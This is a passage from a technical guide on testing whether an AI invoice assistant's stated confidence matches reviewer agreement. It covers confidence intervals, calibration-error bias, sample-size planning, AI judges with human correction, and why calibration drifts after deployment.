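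This method cannot test calibration because it assumes calibration. It uses the mean stated confidence as its estimate of accuracy, so the estimated gap between the two is always zero. For the invoices, it estimates 91.5 percent, and the confidence interval that Kivimäki and colleagues recommend runs from about 91.0 to 92.0 percent. Reviewers agreed with 87.7 percent. The interval is narrow because it assumes every stated confidence is exact and covers only chance variation in how many recommendations are correct. It would not change if agreement fell to 60 percent.

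Their experiments show how heavily the method depends on the assumption. They trained seven kinds of classifier on artificial data, then made hard cases more common without changing the right answer for any kind of case. In the first of two tasks, calibrated confidences gave estimates off by 1.3 points on average. In the second, the accuracy of the two simplest classifiers fell from 80 to 52 percent, and the estimates were off by 15 and 27 points. With recalibrated confidences, the correlation between the estimate's error and the calibration error was at least 0.98 across models and degrees of change. The researchers left out changes in the right answers because every estimator of this kind fails when they change.

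Other monitors that need no verdicts have a similar limit. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alert when alternative versions of a model disagree more on new cases than they did on familiar ones. On hospital records, it flagged a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 more reliably as they added more patients over 85. It raised no alerts during years of natural change that barely affected accuracy, while monitors that only compare the data raised many. But the argument for the method covers only changes in the cases. If the company stops reimbursing alcohol, many recommendations become wrong, but the invoices and the disagreement stay the same.

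Confidence-based estimates are still useful while outcomes are pending. An operator whose last audit found good calibration can use them to see whether this month's invoices are harder. The operator then has to check the estimate against a random audit, because the estimate would not reflect a change in the rules.

### Adding a second AI's verdicts

The company could ask another AI model to judge all 10,000 recommendations. Its verdicts alone would replace the reviewers' errors with the model's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead use a small set of human verdicts to correct a large set of machine ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the estimate as follows, here for one confidence band:

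estimate = λ × (AI's acceptance rate on unreviewed cases) + average over reviewed cases of (human verdict − λ × AI verdict)

Verdicts are 1 or 0, as in the Brier score, and the operator chooses the weight λ. Suppose the AI judge accepts 98 percent of the 5,900 unreviewed invoices in the top band. Of the 100 reviewed invoices, the judge accepts 97 and reviewers accept 93, so the judge's acceptance rate is 4 points too high. With λ = 1, the estimate subtracts this difference from the unreviewed rate, giving 98 − 4 = 94 percent. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge and equals the reviewers' 93 percent.

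For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because the reviewed cases are used to measure the bias. This works only if the reviewed cases are a random sample. If reviewers see only odd-looking invoices, the correction reflects the judge's errors on those invoices alone. Even with a random sample, the estimate measures human agreement, not correctness.

The gain depends on how well the judge identifies the recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose it catches two of the seven rejected invoices in the sample and wrongly rejects one of the other 93. It then matches the reviewers on 94 of 100 cases, but even with the best λ, the combined estimate is only as precise as one from 120 human reviews. If it catches six of the seven, with the same single false rejection, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 340 human reviews.

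Current models often resemble the first judge. Choi and colleagues tested eight models as judges of one another's answers, using a different correction that estimates the judge's two error rates from human labels and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human labels than a random audit, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answered 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the number of labels needed by about 30 percent.

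Prediction-powered inference is less prone to this loss because λ can shrink towards 0 when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) introduced an automatic way to choose λ because inaccurate predictions could make the original method's intervals wider than those from human labels alone. But choosing λ from a few dozen reviews adds uncertainty. The operator should also base its sample size on a realistic estimate of how good the judge is. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating machine verdicts as human ones leads people to underestimate how many human labels they need. Its formulas give the ordinary sample size when the judge is uninformative.

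If a judge gives ratings instead of verdicts, the operator also needs to convert those ratings into estimates of acceptance. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that fitting AI ratings directly to acceptance recovered the share of outputs that people would accept, while rescaling them to match people's average rating did not. For the invoices, the operator would fit the judge's ratings to reviewers' accept-or-reject verdicts, using reviewed cases separate from those used to calculate the correction.

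## What a small review sample can show

In the top band, the assistant stated 97 percent confidence, and reviewers agreed with 93 of the 100 recommendations they checked. If reviewers would agree with exactly 97 percent of the recommendations in the whole band, a random sample of 100 invoices would produce 93 or fewer agreements about 3.1 percent of the time. Two standard methods give opposite answers on whether that is too unlikely to be luck.

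### An interval for one band

Both methods produce a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 percent of samples. "Confidence" here describes the method and is unrelated to the assistant's stated confidence.

The textbook interval takes the observed rate p̂ from n reviews and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 93 out of 100, this gives 88.0 to 98.0 percent. Wilson's method, from 1927, calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the sample. It keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With z = 1.96, the limits are

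(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method uses binomial probabilities directly. Its interval includes every true rate that gives at least a 2.5 percent chance of a result as low as the observed one or lower, and at least a 2.5 percent chance of a result as high or higher. If the true rate is 97 percent, 93 or fewer agreements have a 3.1 percent chance, so the interval includes 97 percent.

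| Method | Interval for 93 out of 100 | Includes 97%? | Share of samples whose interval contains the true rate, if that rate is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 88.0–98.0% | Yes | 80% |
| Wilson | 86.3–96.6% | No | 97% |
| Exact | 86.1–97.1% | Yes | 99% |

The last column shows why the textbook interval is a poor choice near 100 percent. When the true rate is 97 percent, about a fifth of samples contain 99 or 100 agreements, and in both cases the textbook interval misses the true rate. At 99 agreements, it runs from 97.05 to an impossible 100.95 percent. At 100, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100 percent.

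Larger samples don't reliably solve the problem. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the textbook interval contains a true rate of 0.5 percent, which could be the disagreement rate of a very good assistant. That share rises to 94.5 percent at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide for statisticians, reports a consensus against the textbook interval but notes that the SAS statistics package still prints it by default.

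Choosing between the other two methods is harder. The number of agreements is always a whole number, so no ordinary method can produce intervals that contain the true rate exactly 95 percent of the time for every possible rate. The exact method guarantees at least 95 percent and usually exceeds it, which makes its intervals wider. Wilson's method stays near 95 percent but sometimes falls below it. For example, with 100 reviews and a true rate just above 99.82 percent, Wilson intervals contain the true rate only 84 percent of the time.

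Wilson's method is a reasonable choice for routine monitoring, and the exact method is better when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. The company should choose before it sees the verdicts, because the two methods disagree at 93 agreements. Both intervals would include 97 with 94 agreements, and neither would with 92. The company should also decide in advance whether it is looking only for overconfidence, because a one-sided exact test at the 5 percent level would flag this band, with a p-value of 3.1 percent.

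For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that gives very similar results. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simpler. To calculate its best-known form, the operator adds two agreements and two disagreements to the counts and applies the textbook formula, which gives 85.9 to 96.7 percent here. NIST used to call Wilson's method "Agresti–Coull" in its statistics handbook, so an operator that compares its intervals with a vendor's should check the formulas as well as the labels.

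### Four bands at once

The company is testing four bands, and each test adds another chance of a false flag. If all four bands were perfectly calibrated and each test had a 5 percent false-flag rate, at least one band would be flagged 18.5 percent of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent equally among the tests. Each band is then tested at 1.25 percent, which means a 98.75 percent interval and a z of about 2.50 in Wilson's formula.

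| Mean stated confidence | Agreement rate | 95% Wilson interval | 98.75% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 93% | 86.3–96.6% | 83.8–97.2% |
| 90% | 84% | 75.6–89.9% | 72.9–91.1% |
| 78% | 76% | 66.8–83.3% | 64.0–84.9% |
| 60% | 66% | 56.3–74.5% | 53.5–76.6% |

The stated confidence lies outside the interval in the top two bands without the correction, but within it in every band once the correction is applied. The company therefore cannot say with 95 percent confidence that any particular band is miscalibrated.

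The company may still be able to say that the assistant is overconfident overall. The volume-weighted average gap is +3.8 points with a standard error of 1.85, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.4 points and excludes zero. If the company chose this figure in advance as its main test, it needs no correction for the number of bands. The 400 reviews therefore provide some evidence of overconfidence but do not reliably show which bands are overconfident.

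### Why ECE is too high in small samples

ECE is calculated from the absolute size of each gap, so a lucky sample in one band and an unlucky one in another both increase it. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant will therefore almost never have a measured ECE of zero.

Suppose the assistant is perfectly calibrated on the invoices, so that each band's true agreement rate equals its mean stated confidence. With 100 reviews per band, the observed rate would differ from the true rate by an average of 1.3 points in the top band, and by 2.4, 3.3 and 3.9 points in the bands below. Weighting these differences by volume gives an average ECE of 0.019. With 25 reviews per band, the average ECE would roughly double to 0.040.

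The assistant's measured ECE of 0.044 therefore overstates its true calibration error, but subtracting 0.019 would overcorrect. Sampling error inflates ECE most when calibration is perfect. When a band's true gap is large compared with the sampling error, chance makes the measured gap too big about as often as too small, so the errors roughly cancel.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the inflation by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracy of ten image classifiers, then generated artificial results from the curves so that they could compare the measured calibration error with the true one. Their version of ECE is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. With 200 cases and 15 bands of equal width, perfectly calibrated models routinely had large measured errors. In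 one comparison with 200 cases, a measured error of 12 percent could come from a true error of either 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Even with 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured error of 2 percent.

Measured calibration error is too small when confidence bands are so wide that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within them. Narrower bands contain fewer cases each, which can make the measured error too large. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bands grows with the sample size, and that it was four or fewer for perfectly calibrated models. They also found that bands with equal numbers of cases consistently gave less biased estimates than bands of equal width.

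Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bands. The operator starts with two equal-count bands and keeps adding bands as long as the agreement rate rises from each band to the next. They compared three recalibration methods on the ten classifiers and used the fitted curves to decide which method was best for each. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as the curves for three classifiers, and choosing by ECE with the new rule did so for seven. The rule depends on the true agreement rate rising with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for classifiers trained in the usual way, but an operator shouldn't assume it for a language model's verbalized confidence.

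Equal-width bands remain common. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) both use ten, covering confidences from 0 to 1. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that ECE depends on the number of bands, but reports it because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it. With ten equal-width bands, at least 6,000 of the 10,000 invoice cases would fall into the last one. An operator can therefore compare the ECE in a vendor's brochure with its own only if both used similar bands and sample sizes.

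### What chance alone would produce

The operator can find out how much ECE to expect from chance by simulating a perfectly calibrated assistant. The simulation keeps the stated confidences of the 400 reviewed invoices but replaces each verdict with a random one, so that an invoice with 97 percent confidence gets an agreement with probability 0.97. The operator then computes ECE from the simulated verdicts, with the same bands and weights as before, and repeats the procedure at least a thousand times.

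If every invoice has its band's mean confidence, about 5 percent of the simulated ECEs exceed 0.034, and fewer than 1 percent reach the measured 0.044. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the assistant's results as a whole, which agrees with the interval for the average gap. The method also works with any other calibration measure and any choice of bands, because the simulated samples have the same small-sample bias as the real one.

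A related correction estimates the size of the error. The expected square of a measured gap equals the square of the true gap plus the sampling variance, so the operator can subtract an estimate of that variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), from each band's squared gap. For the invoices, the correction reduces the volume-weighted squared gap from 0.0021 to 0.0010, so about half of the apparent miscalibration is what chance would be expected to add. In the 70–84 percent band, the corrected value is negative because the measured gap of 2 points is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. The operator should keep such negative values when averaging, since setting them to zero would bring back some of the bias.

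*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) builds an interval around a corrected estimate of this kind. The estimate's random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as usual, if the model is miscalibrated, but shrinks faster and follows a different distribution if the model is calibrated. The interval allows for both cases and includes zero whenever the estimate is small enough for chance to explain.

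They compared it with the bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the reviewed cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error each time. In simulations with 100 cases, the bootstrap's 90 percent intervals contained the true error much less than 90 percent of the time when that error was small. This is probably because the bootstrap treats the observed verdicts as fully representative, so it carries a gap that arose by chance into the new samples as if it were real. The simulation from stated confidences avoids this because it starts from a gap of zero.

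The choice of confidence interval can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the corrected estimate of calibration error was 4.5 percent. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 percent, which suggests miscalibration, but Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3 percent, which includes zero error. They also tested the stated confidence of four small language models on 100 business ethics questions. With 20 confidence bands, ordinary expected calibration error was 37.3 percent for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0 percent for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2 percent for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated by their method.

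With 20 bands and 100 questions, the average band contained five answers, so an ECE of 7 or 9 percent is unsurprising even for a well-calibrated model. But the theory behind the interval assumes that confidences cover the whole range and that every band keeps gaining cases as the sample grows. Stated confidences that bunch at a few round numbers do not fit these assumptions. Simulating from the stated confidences is safer for such a system because it uses the values the system gave.

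### How many reviews to plan for

An operator can work out before it starts whether its sample will be large enough. Suppose the assistant states 95 percent in some band, and the company wants to know if agreement there falls to 90. It chooses a 5 percent chance of a false flag and an 80 percent chance of catching the fall, which statisticians call 80 percent power. With p₀ as the stated rate and p₁ as the rate it wants to detect, the usual approximate formula is

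n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

This gives 185 reviews. With 100, the company would miss the fall about 45 percent of the time.

The formula treats the 95 percent as fixed, which is correct when that figure is the stated confidence. If it is last month's agreement rate, it has its own sampling error, and the company needs about 435 reviews in each month to detect the same fall.

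To estimate a rate instead of testing one, the company uses the formula n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² from *Confidence interval for a proportion*, where d is the margin of error.

| Aim, for one band | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| Detect that a stated 95% is really 90% | 185 |
| Detect that a stated 97% is really 93% | about 190 |
| Detect that a stated 97% is really 95% | about 670 |
| Detect that a stated 97% is really 96% | about 2,500 |
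| Estimate a rate near 95% to within 2 points | about 456 |
| Estimate a rate near 95% to within 1 point | about 1,825 |

Halving the gap or the margin requires roughly four times as many reviews. The detection figures are for a single band, and they rise when the company corrects for testing several. To detect a fall from 95 to 90 percent in any of four bands with the Bonferroni correction, the company needs about 254 reviews in each band, or just over 1,000 altogether.

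Roelofs and colleagues report needing much larger samples. In their simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent. Their task was harder because they used ECE to look for miscalibration over the whole range from 0 to 1. The figures in the table apply when the operator names a band and a direction in advance. They are also lower because agreement rates near 100 percent vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50 percent.

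A margin of error in percentage points can be misleading when disagreements are rare. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) stresses the importance of defining the margin relative to the size of the proportion. If reviewers reject 5 percent of recommendations, a margin of 2 points is 40 percent of the rejection rate. If they reject 1 percent, the same margin is twice the rate. Reducing the margin to 40 percent of that 1 percent rate, or 0.4 points, takes about 2,400 reviews.

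When a sample of n reviews contains no disagreements, the rule of three puts the true disagreement rate at no more than about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 60 reviews, that limit is 5 percent. The rule works because a true rate of d produces n straight agreements with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when d is close to 3/n. The limit is one-sided, so software that prints a two-sided exact interval will show an upper limit of about 6 percent instead. A single disagreement among the 60 reviews raises the one-sided limit to 7.7 percent.

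By this rule, the company needs about 100 agreements in a row to show that a stated 97 percent is not too high. An assistant whose true agreement rate is exactly 97 percent would reach 100 in a row only 5 percent of the time, and one at 99 percent only 37 percent of the time. A company that wants to certify a threshold should therefore plan for a sample large enough to allow some disagreements.

### Several reviews by one person

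All the calculations so far assume that the verdicts are independent. Suppose five reviewers each checked 20 of the 100 invoices in the top band. If one of them is strict, their 20 verdicts will lean towards rejection together, so they carry less information than 20 verdicts from 20 people. The size of the loss depends on the within-person correlation ρ, which measures how similar two verdicts by the same reviewer tend to be after allowing for the overall rate. With m reviews per person,

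effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 reviews per person, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the divisor 1.95, so 100 reviews give about as much information as 51 independent ones. At an average agreement rate of 93 percent, this correlation means that reviewers' long-run rates typically differ from the average by about 6 points. Some reviewers would accept 87 percent of the band and others 99, which is not an extreme difference between colleagues.

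*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* shows how to account for this correlation in the interval. The operator solves Wilson's equation as usual but replaces n with the effective sample size. With an effective size of 51 instead of 100, the interval for the top band widens from 86.3–96.6 percent to 82.6–97.4 percent and includes the stated 97, even without a correction for four bands. If the other bands have the same correlation, the average gap of +3.8 points is also no longer clearly different from zero. The simulation of chance ECE needs a similar adjustment, because independent simulated verdicts vary less than verdicts from five real people.

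Each additional review from the same people adds less information. With a correlation of 0.05, five reviewers can never provide more than 100 effective reviews, even if they check thousands of invoices each. Twenty reviewers who check five invoices each provide 83 effective reviews from the original 100. An operator with a fixed budget should spread the sample over as many qualified reviewers as possible and assign invoices to them at random, because otherwise a strict reviewer and a difficult customer look the same in the data.

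The same problem arises with any group of similar cases. If 30 of the 100 sampled invoices come from one supplier and have the same unusual layout, the assistant will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. The operator can then treat the supplier as the group and use the same formula.

### Many cells and the worst one

Testing customer types and other groupings separately can reveal gaps that don't show in the totals, but the number of tests grows quickly. Four confidence bands and five customer types make 20 cells. If the assistant is perfectly calibrated in all of them and the operator tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Repeating the tests each week raises that chance further.

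Correcting for 20 tests requires 99.75 percent intervals. The number of reviews needed to detect a fall from 95 to 90 percent then rises from 185 to about 330 per cell, or more than 6,600 in total. If the company divides its 400 reviews among the 20 cells, each gets 20. A cell with 19 agreements out of 20 has a 95 percent Wilson interval from 76 to 99 percent, even before the correction. With so few reviews, the company is better off naming two or three groupings it has reason to worry about and testing only those. It can still look at the other cells for ideas, as long as it tests them on new reviews.

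New reviews are also necessary because the cell with the lowest observed agreement rate is there partly by chance. Suppose the company reviews 100 invoices from each of 20 customer types, all with a true agreement rate of 95 percent. The lowest observed rate will be about 90.6 percent on average, but the expected rate for that same customer type next month will still be 95 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

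Choosing the customer type with the worst result in a small sample can easily make a useless fix look successful. If the company rewrites the assistant's prompt for that type and agreement rises from 90.6 to 95 percent, the new prompt may have had no effect. To find out, the company could take several customer types with poor results, change the prompt for a random half of them, and see whether those improve more than the others. If it only wants to know how bad the worst customer type is, it should choose the type using one set of reviews and measure it using another. Similarly, a customer type that skips review because of last month's excellent result will probably do worse than that result suggests.

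### No significant gap

A stated confidence that falls inside the interval does not show that the band is calibrated. In the 70–84 percent band, the stated confidence is 78 percent and the interval runs from 66.8 to 83.3 percent, so the true gap could be anywhere from −5 to +11 points. The 100 reviews cannot rule out an 11-point overconfidence, which would matter a great deal to a company that relied on the band.

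A smaller sample makes a test less likely to detect a calibration error. If the company had reviewed 25 invoices from the 85–94 percent band and reviewers had accepted 21, the agreement rate would still be 84 percent, but the interval would run from 65 to 94 percent and include the stated 90. Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval for calibration error touches zero, a provider can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data. They are right, but a provider can usually get such an interval by testing on very little data. A buyer should ask for the upper end of the interval, because it shows how large an error the test could have missed.

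To show that a band is well calibrated, the operator has to decide how large a gap it can tolerate, then collect enough reviews for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that limit. If the tolerance is 2 points either way and the assistant's stated 95 percent is exactly right, about 1,250 reviews give an 80 percent chance of showing this. That is nearly seven times as many as the operator needs to detect a fall to 90 percent. With 100 reviews per band, it may detect serious overconfidence, but it cannot confirm calibration to within a few points.

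## Why the match changes after deployment

A review sample describes the assistant only during the months it came from. Calibration drift is a change over time in the relation between stated confidence and the agreement rate, and most of its causes can arise without any change to the assistant. If the gap between the two widens by more than chance would explain, the operator needs to find the cause before reacting. For example, lowering the stated confidence is the wrong response if the gap widened only because a stricter reviewer joined the team.

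### Case mix

Easy and hard cases can share a confidence band. Suppose 90 percent of the invoices in one band are routine bills and 10 percent are construction contracts, and human reviewers agree with the assistant on 98 percent of the bills and 70 percent of the contracts. The band's agreement rate is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or 95.2 percent. If the company takes on more construction firms and contracts reach 30 percent of the band, the rate falls to 89.6 percent, even though the assistant handles each kind of invoice as well as before.

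*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of why medical AI deteriorates, defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the probability of each right answer given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Its example is a model trained on elderly patients and then used for younger ones, where the same diagnostic logic applies to both.

A new case mix causes drift only if the stated confidence does not reflect how hard the cases are. If the assistant had stated 98 percent on the routine bills and 70 percent on the contracts, the additional contracts would have fallen into a lower band, and every gap would have stayed at zero. The overall agreement rate would still have dropped, but mean stated confidence would have dropped with it. An operator that tracks only the overall agreement rate would mistake the drop for a fault in the assistant.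 A harmful change in the mix widens a band's gap in the band table, while agreement within each case type stays the same.

### Base rates

A system that estimates the probability of an event, such as a default or a duplicate invoice, relies partly on how common the event was in its training data. If the event becomes rarer but looks the same when it occurs, every estimate is too high. The correction is simplest in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

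accurate odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If an event's prevalence falls from 50 to 25 percent, its base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/3, so the accurate odds for each case are a third of the stated odds. A stated 80 percent, which is odds of 4, should then be odds of 4/3, or 57 percent. A stated 97 percent should be 92 percent, and a stated 60 percent should be 33 percent. The stated confidence is too high in every case, and the gap is largest in the middle of the range. Every case shifts by the same amount in log-odds, so the order of the cases, the AUROC and the regression slope do not change.

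The effect is harder to see in the invoice table because each confidence band mixes "pay" and "refuse" recommendations. If the share of invalid invoices falls from 20 to 10 percent, a "refuse" at 80 percent confidence is right only 64 percent of the time, while a "pay" at the same confidence is right 90 percent of the time. In a band with equal numbers of each, 77 percent of the recommendations are right and the gap is only +3 points. An operator that suspects a base-rate change should split each band by recommendation.

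Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found the same pattern in loans from the American online lender LendingClub. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6 percent in the 2013 loans to 23.3 percent in the 2016 loans. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers slightly better than they had ranked 2013 borrowers outside the training data, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.66, but their ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081. Adding one constant to each model's log-odds, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029.

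This correction used the 2016 outcomes, so it helps explain the error, but a lender could not have applied it in time. Shoeibi and colleagues also trained new models on 2016 loans. These ranked 2016 borrowers only slightly better than the old models did (AUROC was 0.008 to 0.016 higher), so there was no sign of a large change in which kinds of borrowers default.

The reason for the higher default rate is unknown. The public data include only loans that had reached a final status, and the documentation does not give the date when collection ended. If many 2016 borrowers were still repaying then, early defaulters would be overrepresented, and part of the rise would come from leaving out loans that were still being repaid. The study also doesn't show that the meaning of the labels changed, since it kept the definition of default fixed. When the researchers altered labels to see what their tests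 could detect, the tests clearly detected only the largest alteration, 9.2 percent of the labels, and only with one of the three model types. They could have missed smaller changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default.

### The link between inputs and outcomes

Sometimes the same inputs come to predict different outcomes, a change in P(Y | X) that Guan and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose fraudsters learn to copy valid purchase-order numbers. The share of invoices with a matching number that are genuine falls from 99 percent to 93 percent, but the assistant still states 98 percent confidence. No single constant corrects the stated confidence, because the error affects only invoices with a matching number. The shift can also lower the AUROC, since the assistant now ranks some bad invoices above good ones. If reviewers trust the matching number too, they will keep agreeing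 with the assistant, and the problem will show up only in later outcomes.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk of death was 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6 percent, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8 percent.

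The patients had riskier profiles than before but survived more often. Better surgery and aftercare would explain this, because they lower the risk for any given profile. A lower base rate alone cannot explain it. If deaths had become rarer while the patients who died looked the same as before, fewer patients would have had high-risk profiles, and the average prediction would have fallen too.

### Updates to the system

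A company that rents a language model may not know when the model changes. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, its safety policies and the infrastructure it runs on without changing the address that customers' software calls. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that, in an audit, the model in the compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues, who used the same model name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

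The operator's own changes can have similar effects. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new prompt templates, changes to how a system retrieves documents, and updates to the documents themselves, all of which can alter a system's behaviour while the surrounding product's code stays the same. If the invoice assistant looks up suppliers' contracts, reorganizing the contract archive could change its recommendations even if nobody changes the model.

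An update can affect confidence and accuracy differently. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to describe their own behaviour consistently, cites evidence that calibration can worsen after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. A new version might therefore be right more often and still have a wider gap between confidence and accuracy. How the system obtains its confidence also matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which verbalized confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, whereas Karmakar and Chatterjee found the opposite for small models on hard questions. A vendor that switches between the two can therefore suddenly shift every confidence band, in either direction, without changing any recommendation.

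Software that handles the confidence can cause drift too. Suppose a new release of the invoice software records 100 percent whenever it cannot read the assistant's reply, as the annotation tool described earlier did with imported labels. This moves 500 invoices from lower bands into the top one, and reviewers agree with the assistant on 80 percent of them. The top band's agreement rate falls from 93 to 92 percent, and its gap grows from 4 to about 5 points. A monthly sample of 100 would probably miss this change. The number of invoices at exactly 100 percent is a much clearer sign, because it jumps by 500 on the day of the release.

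Studies that follow one language model's stated confidence through successive updates are hard to find. Confidence Bench showed that newer models are not always better calibrated, but it compared different products at one time. The nearest evidence concerns a different ability. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested how well simulated survey answers from three successive releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched human data. The two older releases matched the sign of the human result on 13 of 14 test pairs, and the newest matched it on 10. With so few pairs, the ranking is uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. The result is still a reason to check each new version rather than assume it has improved.

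### Reviewers, rules and labels

The agreement rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the assistant. With the error rates assumed earlier, reviewers agree with about 93 percent of the recommendations in the top confidence band, of which 97 percent are correct. If new reviewers accept only 90 percent of correct recommendations instead of 95 percent, agreement falls to 88 percent, and the assistant appears to have become five points more overconfident.

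Less careful reviewing can also hide a decline in the assistant's accuracy. After a year of mostly good recommendations, reviewers may check less carefully and accept 98 percent of correct recommendations and 50 percent of wrong ones. If the share of correct recommendations falls from 97 to 93 percent over the same year, agreement rises from 92.8 to 94.6 percent. The band table would then show better calibration even though the assistant had become less accurate.

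A new rule can also change what reviewers accept. If the company stops reimbursing alcohol, reviewers will rightly begin to reject some recommendations that they would have accepted before. Guan and colleagues likewise count new clinical guidelines as concept shift. It is important for an operator to distinguish a new rule from a stricter reviewer, because the assistant has to learn the rule but shouldn't imitate one person's strictness.

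Recorded outcomes can change in the same way, because they depend on what people notice and write down. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that recorded delirium became more common at a German heart and diabetes hospital while staff were working extensively to recognize and treat it better. Some of the new cases were probably patients whom staff would earlier have missed. The researchers excluded the hospital's data from before 2017 because they feared that cases had been mislabelled. A model trained on those years would later have appeared to understate the risk of delirium, even if patients became delirious no more often.

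### When acting on a recommendation changes the outcome

A model can look overconfident after deployment because people act on its warnings and prevent the events it predicted. Suppose a hospital model gives some patients a 40 percent risk of deteriorating, which is accurate for patients who receive ordinary care. The model alerts staff to every patient above 30 percent, and early treatment prevents half of the expected cases. Only 20 percent of the patients with a stated risk of 40 percent then deteriorate, so the model looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. Patients with a stated risk of 20 percent trigger no alert, and 20 percent of them deteriorate, as predicted. This effect therefore produces a gap between stated and observed risk that appears only above the alert threshold and starts when staff begin to act on the alerts.

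Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, calls this problem label feedback and warns that it makes delayed outcomes hard to interpret as independent truth. Comparing treated patients with those whose alerts staff ignored does not solve the problem, because staff usually had a reason for ignoring an alert. Randomly choosing which alerts to show would separate the model's errors from the effect of treatment, but few hospitals would accept that.

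When the assistant recommends refusing an invoice, the company might phone the supplier, who corrects the invoice and gets paid. If the log records only whether the company eventually paid, the recommendation would count as a mistake. Reviewers avoid this error if they judge the invoice as it stood when the assistant checked it.

### What long-run hospital studies found

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals nationwide, then tested them, unchanged, on nine further years of admissions. All seven still ranked patients about as well as at the start, with AUROCs around 0.75, but they overstated risk. The overstatement grew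 over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the machine-learning models.

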